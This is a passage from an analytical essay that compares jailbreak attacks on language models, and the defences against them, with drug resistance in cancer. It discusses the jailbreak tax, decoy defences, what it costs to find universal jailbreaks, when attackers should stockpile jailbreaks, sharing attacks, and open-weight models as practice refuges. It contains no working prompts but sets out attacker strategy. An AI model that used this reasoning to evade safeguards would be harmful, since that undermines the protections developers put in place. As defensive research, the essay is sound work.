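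Developers can reduce the harm from false alarms in other ways. GPT-5.6 Sol's system pauses a reply when its activation classifiers, which read the model's internal activations as a probe does, detect a possible problem. Another model then checks the reply, so a false alarm may only cause a short wait. Developers can also save their strictest safeguards for the most dangerous subjects. In tests that Davies described in December 2025, jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Concentrating layers this way spares most users from them but leaves other subjects much less protected.

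### Layers that act on the attacker

Account bans and identity checks act on the person instead of the attack. If an account's behaviour looks risky enough, OpenAI may review it, monitor it more closely, restrict what the model will do for it, or suspend or ban it. Chemotherapy has no close counterpart to this, because a drug's effect on a cell doesn't depend on the cell's earlier behaviour.

This makes searching for a jailbreak harder. Bounty hunters can keep trying after a refusal, but an ordinary attacker risks a ban. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production system took 30 hours to find, which is about 3,400 queries at the campaign's average pace of 114 an hour. If Anthropic had banned each account after 20 blocked attempts, the attacker would have needed about 85 accounts if the system had blocked half of the queries, and nine if it had blocked only one in 20.

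Account monitoring isn't fully independent of the other layers, since it relies largely on what they flag. An attack that no classifier flags doesn't make a ban more likely. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak may never send the failed attempts that would have been flagged, so bans hinder people who search for jailbreaks more than people who reuse them. Monitoring can still catch some attacks that the other layers miss by looking across conversations, where a series of individually harmless requests may reveal a harmful plan.

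Account-level enforcement also lets a developer vary the dose. OpenAI applies its stricter refusals only to high-risk accounts, so other users avoid the extra false refusals. A mistake does more harm, though, because a wrongly flagged user may lose much more than one answer. OpenAI itself calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool. It lets companies attach an identifier to each end user's requests, so that OpenAI can restrict one person without cutting off the whole company.

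Identity checks, by contrast, relax safeguards for people the developer trusts. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives approved security professionals broader access to GPT-6 Astra. In one test, the model built a working demonstration of an exploit in 92% of tasks with this access, compared with 2.4% without it.

An attacker who takes over a trusted account therefore doesn't need a jailbreak for those tasks, because the account loosens several safeguards at once. To limit the damage, OpenAI keeps its monitoring on and still blocks the most dangerous requests. It also requires individual members to use stronger account security. In a broader test of arbitrary cybersecurity requests, GPT-6 Astra fully completed only 3.5% of them, even with Daybreak Blue access.

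## Does evading safeguards cost an attack anything?

An attack that gets past every safeguard layer can still fail if the answer it obtains is wrong. Many jailbreaks disguise a request or bury it in other text, which can make the model worse at answering. This loss is called the jailbreak tax. Its counterpart in cancer is the cost of resistance, and some doctors have designed a treatment that relies on it.

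### The cost of resistance

A resistant cell often uses energy for its defences that a sensitive cell can use to grow. Soyano, Brady-Nicholls and colleagues (2026) report in *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* that breast cancer cells that pump out chemotherapy drugs grow more slowly than sensitive cells when the drug is absent. But resistance isn't always such a disadvantage, and some mutations in the oestrogen receptor gene may hinder a cell very little.

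Doctors usually give the highest dose a patient can tolerate. This kills the sensitive cells and leaves their space and nutrients to the resistant ones, an effect biologists call competitive release. Adaptive therapy tries to prevent this by pausing treatment while many sensitive cells are still alive. During the pause the sensitive cells grow back and crowd out the resistant ones, so the drug should still work when doctors restart it.

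Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, modelled this competition in prostate cancer. In their model, the growth rate of the resistant cells is proportional to

1 − (R + αS) ÷ K

where R and S are the numbers of resistant and sensitive cells, and K is the largest number of cells the tumour can support. The competition coefficient α measures how strongly a sensitive cell holds back the resistant cells, compared with the effect of one more resistant cell.

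When resistant cells are rare, their number falls once S exceeds K/α. Before its trial, the team assumed that α was 2, which would require sensitive cells to fill more than half the available room. It later estimated from the patients' data that α was 6, which lowers the threshold to a sixth. In simulations with α at 6, three or four well-timed pauses nearly eliminated the resistant cells. If α is below 1, sensitive cells can never make the resistant ones decline.

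### A trial in prostate cancer

The trial enrolled 17 men whose prostate cancer had spread and kept growing despite treatment to suppress testosterone. They took abiraterone, which blocks testosterone production, including by the tumour. Doctors tracked the amount of cancer by measuring PSA, a protein in the blood. They stopped the drug when a man's PSA had fallen by more than half and restarted it when his PSA returned to its original level. Zhang and colleagues compared these men with 16 others at the same hospital whose PSA had also halved but who had chosen continuous treatment.

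| | Adaptive (17 men) | Continuous (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until scans showed progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Men without progression at the last report | 4 | 0 |

The men on adaptive therapy also spent 46% of their time in the trial off the drug. Simulations suggested that many of those whose cancer progressed had stayed on the drug too long in each cycle, because doctors waited for scans before stopping it.

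The differences are large, but the trial wasn't randomised, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected survival. *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial* (Mistry, 2021) criticised the first report, which covered 11 men, for leaving out blood measurements that predict how well patients do on abiraterone. The report also compared the men with 546 patients from an earlier trial, which had included people whose PSA never halved.

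In *Response to Mistry*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) agreed that the comparison groups were imperfect. They published figures showing that the two groups at their own hospital had similar PSA levels and tumour grades, but doctors hadn't routinely taken one of the blood measurements in the continuous group. The team had planned a randomised trial to confirm the result but dropped it because doctors had started giving abiraterone earlier in the disease.

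A randomised trial in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands is comparing adaptive with continuous treatment. ANZUP's *ANZadapt* page lists it as in follow-up and gives no results. According to BiotechHunter's *Phase II Randomised Controlled Trial of Patient-specific Adaptive vs. Continuous Abiraterone*, the trial has 168 participants and should finish its main data collection in November 2027.

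Older randomised trials found no advantage in pausing hormone treatment over giving it continuously. Zhang and colleagues argue that one of these trials treated patients for eight months before the first pause, which would have killed nearly all the sensitive cells. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from simulations run after the result was known.

A recent mouse experiment shows more clearly when adaptive therapy fails. In *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer*, Pressley, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) gave five mice a targeted drug continuously and five others the same drug with pauses. Mice survived an average of 221 days on continuous treatment, 127 days on adaptive therapy and 52 days untreated. The untreated tumours had grown exponentially, with little sign that cells were competing for room. Sensitive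 cells that regrew during a pause therefore added to the tumour without holding back the resistant ones. The team's models also suggested that cells gained resistance under treatment faster than they lost it during pauses.

### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, defined the corresponding cost for jailbreaks as

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

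They counted accuracy only when the model gave an answer, so that refusals wouldn't inflate the tax.

It is hard to tell whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work. The team therefore made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, and then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers. The jailbreak that did the most damage reduced accuracy in mathematics by 92%, while others hardly reduced it. The loss of accuracy had no clear relation to a jailbreak's success rate, and it was no smaller for larger models. An attack success rate that counts every answer as a success can therefore greatly exaggerate how much useful help an attacker gets.

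Cunningham and colleagues also found large losses when they tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other, a tax of 56% and 34%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the first attack left the model only slightly better than chance. Even so, they warned that the difference between the two attacks suggested attackers could find others with a lower tax.

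### Stronger models lose less

By May 2026 the jailbreak tax had become much smaller for the best models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five benchmarks, mostly in biology. Nineteen encoded the request, and the others used methods such as role-play and false instructions. Most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. The team tried ten ways of asking each question, with and without the jailbreak, and kept the best score, since a determined attacker would also look for the best wording.

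The table compares the weakest model with the strongest, which the team set to reason for as long as it could before answering. The jailbroken scores are averages over all 28 jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal → jailbroken | Tax | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, normal → jailbroken | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
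| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning problems) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |
| Average | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

Nearly two-thirds of the average tax on Opus 4.6 comes from CloningScenarios. On the other four benchmarks it averages only 3.5%.

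Weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode the request, and Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. The tax also tended to be higher on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, the tax averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Reasoning before answering raised normal scores by 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by one point on WMDP Bio. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differed in other ways.

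The trend with model size contradicts Nikolić and colleagues' earlier finding, perhaps because the two teams used different jailbreaks. Some of the most damaging jailbreaks in the earlier study had another AI model rewrite the request, which can lose or change details that even an excellent model can't recover. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and codes from which the original question could be recovered, so a better model could do more with it.

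The tax may still be high when a model works as an agent on a long task with tools. In a preliminary test of nine jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, the average tax was 40% on biology tasks, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the question benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues adapted the jailbreaks only roughly to this setting, and a skilled attacker might lose much less.

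### The strongest attack costs almost nothing

The average tax over 28 jailbreaks is also the wrong figure for judging the danger, because most of them no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, and attackers will mostly use the ones that do. The strongest was an automated attack that got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the classifier, with a tax below 5% on each of the three models tested. On Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the tax was about 2%. Versions of the attack that evaded the classifier better didn't have a higher tax, so defenders had no trade-off to exploit in this case.

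Some elaborate codes also evaded the classifier, up to 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Suppose success in the replicator equation means getting a correct answer, and two attacks both evade the classifier 92% of the time, one with a 5% tax and the other with a tax of one-third. The ratio of the first to the second would grow by a factor of about 1.4 each round, so if they started out equally common, the first would be about six times as common after five rounds. The jailbreak tax therefore favours jailbreaks with a low tax, but it doesn't push attackers back to plain requests, which the safeguards block.

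### Can a safety case rely on the tax?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A developer might argue in a safety case that jailbreaking makes a model's answers too poor to help anybody build a weapon. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on this loss of quality (the jailbreak tax) unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task.

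They have a good case, partly because the danger depends on how capable the model remains after a jailbreak. With an average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking still outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five benchmarks. If a developer considers the weaker model dangerous without safeguards, a capability loss of a few percent doesn't make the stronger one safe.

But small losses compound over a long project. Suppose an untrained person needs ten correct answers and can't check any of them. A model that is right 90% of the time gets all ten right in 35% of attempts. A tax of 7.7% on each answer cuts that to 16%, and a tax of 33.1% to 0.6%. Compounding may be one reason the tax was so high in the agent test.

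But an attacker needs a jailbreak only for the questions that the safeguards block. If they block two of the ten questions, a 7.7% tax lowers the chance of complete success only from 35% to 30%. The attacker can also ask the same question several times and compare the answers. With the strongest attack's 2% tax, the chance would be 28% even if all ten questions needed a jailbreak. The tax may slow some attackers, but a developer can't count on it to stop the best ones.

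### Would leaving an old jailbreak open hold back new ones?

Nobody appears to have tried adaptive therapy on jailbreaks, so the comparison is inferred from separate research on cancer and jailbreaks. The equivalent would be to leave a known jailbreak open, or occasionally relax a safeguard, in the hope that familiar attacks would keep new ones rare.

Adaptive therapy works only if sensitive cells take up room that resistant cells need. Jailbreaks don't compete in this way, because one person's use of an old jailbreak doesn't stop anybody else from trying a new one. In the tumour model, this amounts to setting α to zero, and the closest parallel is the lung tumours in the mouse experiment. The replicator equation can hide this lack of competition because it tracks shares, which always add up to 100%. If an old and a new jailbreak are used equally often and attempts with the old one then grow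 ninefold, the new one's share falls from 50% to 10%, even though people use it as often as before.

A patient can live for years with a tumour that doctors keep at a tolerable size, but during a pause in safeguards, a single successful request for help with a weapon may do intolerable harm. New jailbreaks also wouldn't disappear during the pause, since people can save them for later.

But attackers have limited time, and an easy way in may make them less willing to search for a better one. There is evidence for this in ordinary computer security. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that the high initial effort of building an exploit makes attackers put off building new ones. Their model predicts that people who attack many computers at once will use only one vulnerability per software version, choose mostly easy ones and be slow to adopt new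 ones. A large collection of real attacks showed this pattern. An earlier version of the model, in Allodi and Massacci's *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), linked the development of new exploits to software updates rather than to the discovery of new vulnerabilities. By analogy, a patch could prompt a search that attackers would otherwise have put off.

This supports leaving a jailbreak open only if it satisfies attackers without helping them much. An old exploit can satisfy mass attackers because it still gets them into plenty of computers. Someone who wants help with a weapon won't stop at a jailbreak that unlocks only harmless coding advice. An open jailbreak useful enough to end the search is probably too dangerous to leave open. Leaving a jailbreak open might even speed up the search by giving attackers a partial success to build on.

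Defenders can avoid this problem by faking a success for the attacker. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that replaces refusals with decoys, harmless answers that look like the forbidden material. The automated attacks in its tests keep revising a request until a judging model labels the answer a success, so a convincing decoy ends the search early. Across six models and four sets of harmful requests, decoys reduced attack success rates by up to 94 percentage points.

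The benefit of adding decoys varied greatly with the attack. When GPT-4.1-mini had only an output filter, one method that works over several turns of conversation succeeded on 8% to 26% of requests, depending on the set of requests. Adding decoys lowered this to between 0% and 2%. Against another method, adding decoys to the same filter lowered success only from 44–49% to 30–41%.

This is good evidence that an automated search ends sooner when it appears to have succeeded, but the test favoured the defence. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini both to run the attacks and to evaluate them, and the defence refined its decoys until they fooled a similar judge. The attacks also didn't account for decoys. An attacker who expected them could use a different judge or, in cybersecurity, run the code to see whether it worked. Untrained people asking about biology would find it much harder to check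 the answers they got.

Decoys could also harm honest users. The defence acts whenever the model refuses, so if the model wrongly refused a harmless request, the user would get a plausible but useless answer instead of a clear refusal. For a chemistry student, a false answer could be much worse than a mistaken refusal. Zhao and colleagues report no loss of usefulness, but they measured it on ordinary instruction-following tasks, which a model rarely refuses.

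None of this shows that a genuine but low-value jailbreak makes attackers search less for better ones. To find out, a developer could give one of two equally skilled red teams a working minor jailbreak and compare how long each team takes to find a serious one. Until somebody shows a clear benefit, developers have little reason to leave a known jailbreak open, except when patching it would cause too many false refusals.

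### When resistance to one drug exposes a cell to another

Sometimes the change that protects a cell from one drug makes it more vulnerable to a second, which biologists call collateral sensitivity. Soyano and colleagues explain that a resistant cell may come to depend on a chemical pathway or stress response that the second drug can attack. In leukaemia, researchers found that this vulnerability can be temporary, so doctors would have to switch drugs at the right moment. A developer can run both safeguard layers all the time, so they don't have to predict when the weakness will appear.

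The counterpart would be a disguise that hides a request from one layer but makes it more visible to another. Cunningham and colleagues describe something like this. A harmful request scattered through innocent text may get past an input classifier, but the model often has to reassemble it before answering. The result tends to resemble the coded messages that classifiers learn to block, so an exchange classifier can catch it.

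That proves collateral sensitivity only if the exchange classifier catches the disguised request more often than the plain one, and it would probably have caught the plain one too. Zhu and colleagues found that most of their jailbreaks, including many elaborate ones, almost never got past an exchange classifier, but they don't report how often it caught the same requests without a jailbreak, so their results can't settle the question.

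Collateral sensitivity is most likely for questions that could be either harmless or dangerous. A plain question about a toxin could come from a student, and a classifier may reasonably let it through. The same question written in an elaborate code looks much more suspicious, because few students would go to that trouble. But a developer who treats the disguise as evidence of an attack will wrongly block some people who send coded text for good reasons, such as programmers and puzzle fans.

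The strongest attack in the tests by Zhu and colleagues adds text to the question but leaves the question undisguised. They think the added text misleads the classifier while the model ignores it, which would explain the low tax. If so, the question is still readable to any other layer that the added text doesn't affect. A low tax could therefore help defenders whose second layer is sufficiently different from the first.

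Codes are a growing problem for the opposite reason. Anthropic built its exchange classifiers from small Haiku models, but the larger models they protect can read codes that a Haiku model can't. As the protected model improves, putting a request in code reduces the quality of its answer less, but a small classifier may be no better at reading the code. A linear probe might close this gap, because the protected model's activations may reveal what a request means once the model has decoded it well enough to answer.

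## What changes when attackers can plan, copy and change targets?

Unlike cancer cells, attackers can study a safeguard before they try to beat it, save a jailbreak until it is worth more, and share it with people who attack other models, as if a cell could pass its resistance to a cell in another patient. Each of these abilities weakens a different prediction drawn from cancer drug resistance.

### Search cost instead of a mutation rate

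Mutations arise whether or not they help the cell, so they have a measurable rate. Luria and Delbrück estimated this rate for bacteria, and Bozic and colleagues used a mutation rate in their formula for tumours. Attackers choose what to try, so the share of their attempts that works depends on the attacker.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured how large this effect can be. Their technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, describes FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison of four leading models. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly by adapting ideas from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team built 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The team tried all 1,500 on each model and counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful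 requests in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cybersecurity.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
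| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The combinations the expert chose were universal 12 times as often as random combinations on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so no single correction for skill would convert the random rate into the expert's rate on both models. The expert chose the combinations in advance, without tailoring them to any model, so an attacker who learned from each refusal would probably do better.

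The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, the expert's success rates followed nearly the same ranking as those of random search (a rank correlation of 0.93). A low-effort random test can therefore show where a model is weak, but it greatly understates what a skilled attacker could do there.

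Results from public contests also suggest that success depends heavily on the person. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models in a contest run by Gray Swan, and 2.8% of the messages got past the safeguards. If every message had been equally likely to succeed, someone who sent 100 would have had only a 6% chance of failing every time, but 74% of the participants never succeeded. Many of them probably gave up after a few messages, so differences in skill explain only part of this.

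For attacks, the nearest thing to a mutation rate is the cost of a search. Timm and colleagues estimate it as roughly

price of one attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts needed to test each candidate

They assume an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the rest on about 100. An attacker who skips the quick check pays about 5 to 11 times as much. They also count near-identical jailbreaks as partly the same discovery, because an attacker is less likely to come across any of ten versions of one trick than any of ten unrelated tricks. Under these assumptions, finding a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. They found none for biology on either model. The lower figures in the table come from dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks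 found.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit for someone who searches the same kinds of combinations in the same way. It leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which cost more to run but can work better against strong safeguards. According to the notes for The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Gleave says a determined expert can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks.

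Searching for jailbreaks can also quickly become easier if somebody publishes a better tool, or cheaper if an AI company cuts its prices. Account bans make searching harder only if new accounts are hard to get, and Gleave doubts that they are. Anthropic blocks accounts based in China, yet he says everyone he knows there has one, because resellers offer a cheap way around the bans. The earlier estimate that an attacker would struggle to obtain 500 accounts may therefore be too optimistic. Gleave suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make each lost account expensive without requiring users to prove who they are.

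### What skill does to layered safeguards

The earlier calculations for layered safeguards treated each layer's miss rate as fixed, so two independent layers that each missed 1% of attacks took an average of 10,000 tries to beat without feedback. If an expert's attacks are 12 times as likely as random ones to get past each layer, they get past both 1.44% of the time. The expert's advantage multiplies to 144-fold across the two layers, reducing the average to about 70 tries.

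Extra layers therefore widen the gap between novices and experts, and developers can't use miss rates measured with one group to predict how many tries the other will need. An expert may also deliberately look for a bypass that works on more than one layer, which a random search would rarely find. The prediction that different layers work better together than similar ones is more likely to hold, because it compares two systems against the same attackers, but the comparison should include attackers who have studied both systems.

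Planning doesn't guarantee success, however. Gleave has worked on attacks against AI systems for a decade and for most of that time thought the problem was unsolvable. The Cognitive Revolution reports that he now thinks defenders can have the advantage when someone wants detailed harmful help over many turns, because the attacker has to make the model understand a harmful request and keep it cooperating for thousands of tokens without any monitor noticing. He is much less hopeful about subjects such as cybersecurity, where harmful and harmless work look alike.

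### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

Some cancer cells survive treatment by lying dormant, but they can't plan their return around future conditions. Someone who finds a jailbreak can keep it secret until a more capable model makes it more useful.

A blog post from July 2026, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, sets out a simple model of this choice. To "burn" a jailbreak is to use it and so risk having the developer notice and patch it. If using the jailbreak today is worth 1, the expected value of using it after Δ months is

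U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, which falls by half over each half-life h. The second factor is the jailbreak's value if it does work, which rises by 1 each time AI capability doubles, where τ is the doubling time. The post uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, based on estimates by the research organisation METR of the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

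Waiting one more month always reduces the jailbreak's chance of survival by the same proportion. The gain from waiting shrinks in proportion as the value grows, since going from 1 to 2 doubles it but going from 4 to 5 adds only a quarter. The best moment comes when the loss and the gain are equal, which gives a delay of

h/ln 2 − τ

or no delay if the result is negative. The natural logarithm ln 2 is about 0.69. With τ at 4.3 months:

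| Half-life | Best delay | Chance it still works | Expected value (using it today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

An attacker does best to use a jailbreak at once if its half-life is below three months. If the half-life is 12 months, the attacker does best to wait about 13 months. The jailbreak will probably have stopped working by then, but it will be worth four times as much if it still works.

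### How far can we trust the timing model?

The results depend mostly on the half-life, and nobody knows what it is for secret jailbreaks. For comparison, the post cites Ablon and Bogart's estimate that secret software vulnerabilities last a median of about five years before somebody discovers and discloses them. Jailbreaks probably don't last as long against developers who retrain their safeguards every few months. After Amazon reported its Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic patched it within three weeks. By contrast, the public jailbreak for DeepSeek's earlier model lasted longer than the model.

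The equation also assumes that a jailbreak's half-life is constant, but a jailbreak may be most likely to stop working when a more capable model is released, because developers often add new safeguards at the same time. An attacker who waits for the better model has to get past those safeguards.

It also treats a jailbreak as single-use, but an attacker could use one quietly today and again later. With a 12-month half-life, saving it is worth 1.9, while using it now yields 1 and leaves some chance of getting the 1.9 as well. Saving it is therefore better only if using it today has more than about a 53% chance of exposing it. A large hacking campaign might carry that much risk, but a few private requests probably wouldn't. If the developer rarely patches anything, an attacker has little reason to save a jailbreak, because using it will rarely stop it from working.

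How long attackers should wait can depend heavily on how a jailbreak's value grows. If the value doubled every time capability did, rather than rising by 1, attackers should wait indefinitely whenever the half-life is longer than the doubling time. If the value stops growing once a model can do what the attacker wants, waiting after that only adds risk. The post acknowledges that its assumption could be wrong in either direction.

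Attackers should use a jailbreak sooner if they are impatient or have competitors. Suppose an attacker values a reward a year from now half as much as one today. A jailbreak with a 12-month half-life then behaves like one with a six-month half-life, and the best delay falls from 13 months to about four. If four groups hold the same jailbreak, and each alone would give it a half-life of 12 months, its half-life with all four is three months and they should all use it immediately.

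So the model applies best to a patient, well-funded group that has found something nobody else has. The post calls it "reasonably likely" that such groups are already stockpiling jailbreaks, but this is an educated guess, without documented cases. Most known attackers behave differently. The groups that pasted public prompts into Google's Gemini had nothing worth saving, and research on ordinary hackers suggests that many of them put off finding new methods while the old ones work.

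### Attacks that leave no trace

Even a few attackers who hold back a working jailbreak for later would make it harder to judge safeguards by the attacks seen so far. The replicator equation predicts that the most successful attack families will become the most common. A saved jailbreak does not fit this prediction, because it may work better than any attack in circulation while making up none of the attempts.

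Saved jailbreaks also weaken the test proposed earlier, in which a developer searches old traffic for the family of attacks that became common after a patch. If the developer finds no trace of the family, an attacker may have invented it after the patch, or may have had it before then without using it. Collecting more traffic wouldn't tell these cases apart.

The post describes another group that today's attacks don't represent. These people have the skills to build strong jailbreaks, for example from hacking or building AI agents, but don't bother because current models aren't useful enough to them. They may start when models improve, and people who already look for jailbreaks will have reason to spend more on the search. A developer could therefore see few serious attacks on one model and many on its successor, even if the safeguards were equally good.

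When few attacks are detected, the safeguards may be working, or attackers may be waiting or have moved to other targets. Doctors face a milder version of this problem, since a scan can miss a small number of resistant cells, but those cells multiply under treatment until the doctor can see them.

### Sharing without loss

Resistance in a tumour spreads only as fast as the resistant cells divide, but a jailbreak that one person shares can reach thousands of others the same day. Bacteria are a closer match for attackers, because they can pass resistance genes to unrelated bacteria as well as to their own descendants.

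According to The Cognitive Revolution, researchers at Cambridge found that cells of the terrorist group Boko Haram trained one another in jailbreaking, and that the group used language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives.

In FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, copying an existing jailbreak was three to ten times as fast as developing a new one and worked at least as well. *Security Stress Test* reports that the model refused every harmful request when the testers asked directly. The public jailbreak for the previous model took about 15 minutes to apply and worked every time, while two attacks that the testers developed themselves took about 45 and 150 minutes and worked 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the copied attack had almost no jailbreak tax.

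Exact copies work less well when developers monitor the prompts in circulation. Timm and colleagues adapted most of their building blocks instead of copying the published prompts, because they expected AI companies to have patched the exact wording but thought the underlying mechanism would carry over. This fits the earlier finding that rewording old prompts restored much of their success after OpenAI's 2023 update.

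Sharing can nevertheless help defenders, because a widely shared jailbreak is more likely to reach someone who reports it. Unlike cancer cells, attackers therefore have to choose between keeping a jailbreak secret so that it keeps working and sharing it so that more people can use it before defenders patch it.

### Weakly defended models as refuges

Many cancer drugs reach some parts of the body poorly. The best-known example is the brain, where a barrier between the blood and the brain keeps many drugs out. Cancer cells can survive there while the same treatment clears the rest of the body. If only one of two drugs gets through, cells there can become resistant to that drug first. When they spread, they need only one more change to survive both drugs.

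Weakly defended AI models may be refuges for attacks. Open-weight models are the clearest cases, because anyone who runs a copy can leave out the classifiers and account monitoring and face only the model's refusal training. For the safety index introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own services, but ran open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers, to imitate a motivated attacker.

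Refusal training alone has so far been a weak defence. FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one, according to The Cognitive Revolution. A low compliance rate on plain requests is weak evidence that a model will resist attack. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model helped with 0.3% of harmful requests asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when the same short text was added to each.

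These refuges weaken the prediction that attackers will need more tries to defeat layers introduced together than layers introduced one at a time. A developer can launch a model with every layer in place, but attackers can still practise on somebody else's model that has only one. They can practise there without risking a ban, and on their own copy they can see exactly what gets through. Hiding which layer blocked a request on the stronger model therefore gives less protection. How much this matters depends on whether an attack developed on the weaker model still works on the stronger one.

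A refuge can also be a subject that a model defends less well than others. An expert-chosen set of attacks had produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. On Grok 4.5, Timm and colleagues found none for biology, but at least as many as before in each of the other four domains. Gleave attributes this to developers having started with biology, partly because their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and to safeguards taking about a year to mature. Dangerous questions are also easier to identify in biology than in chemistry. Treaties publicly name the main chemical weapons, and the sensitive part is how to make them, which overlaps heavily with ordinary industrial chemistry.

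### Do attacks carry over to stronger models?

Attacks clearly carry over from one model to the next when the developer doesn't patch them, as the DeepSeek case shows. They also carry over to some extent between weakly defended models from different companies. Some of the building blocks that Timm and colleagues tested raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others raised it on one model or in one domain but barely changed it or even lowered it elsewhere.

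The same experiment is good evidence that complete jailbreaks often don't carry over to the best-defended models. Of the 1,500 combinations, 448 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The team screened those two models at a lower reasoning setting than the others, which should have made them easier to break. The models' predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had also withstood the whole set.

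Even if the 448 jailbreaks were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true transfer rate of up to about 1 in 150. They share a small set of building blocks, so the uncertainty is larger. The experiment also tested complete systems, so an attack that got past Fable 5's refusal training but not its classifiers would count as a failure, even though an attacker could build on it. To measure transfer properly, a developer would have to test jailbreaks from weaker models against each safeguard layer separately.

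Other evidence on transfer is mixed. Researchers once created jailbreaks by studying the internals of an open-weight model and used them on closed ones. Gleave says this has become less effective as companies' training methods have become less alike. But CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, describes jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The two accounts may concern different kinds of attack or different targets. Together they suggest that transfer still happens but attackers can't rely on it.

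Transfer may matter most as a head start. Gleave thinks the most potent approach combines persuasion, which gets an attacker most of the way, with an automated search that then makes the attack reliable. An attacker could work out the persuasion on a weak model, where it takes less effort, and run the search only on the strong one. That would make new jailbreaks easier to develop even if no finished jailbreak transferred.

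### Do weaker models draw attackers away?

Attackers can choose which model to target, whereas cancer cells end up in a refuge by chance. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so overall safety depends largely on whichever capable model within reach has the weakest safeguards.

Attackers can still exploit large differences between models. In Gray Swan's November contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The leading companies' newest models differ less. In Gray Swan's standard test for biological weapons, a single attempt had a 2.9% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. These figures count single successes rather than universal jailbreaks, so we can't compare them directly with FAR.AI's costs.

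Developers also differ in which jailbreaks they fix. According to Gleave, one company may treat a universal jailbreak as a top priority while another has no plans to fix it, so a technique can stop working on one company's model and still work on another's.

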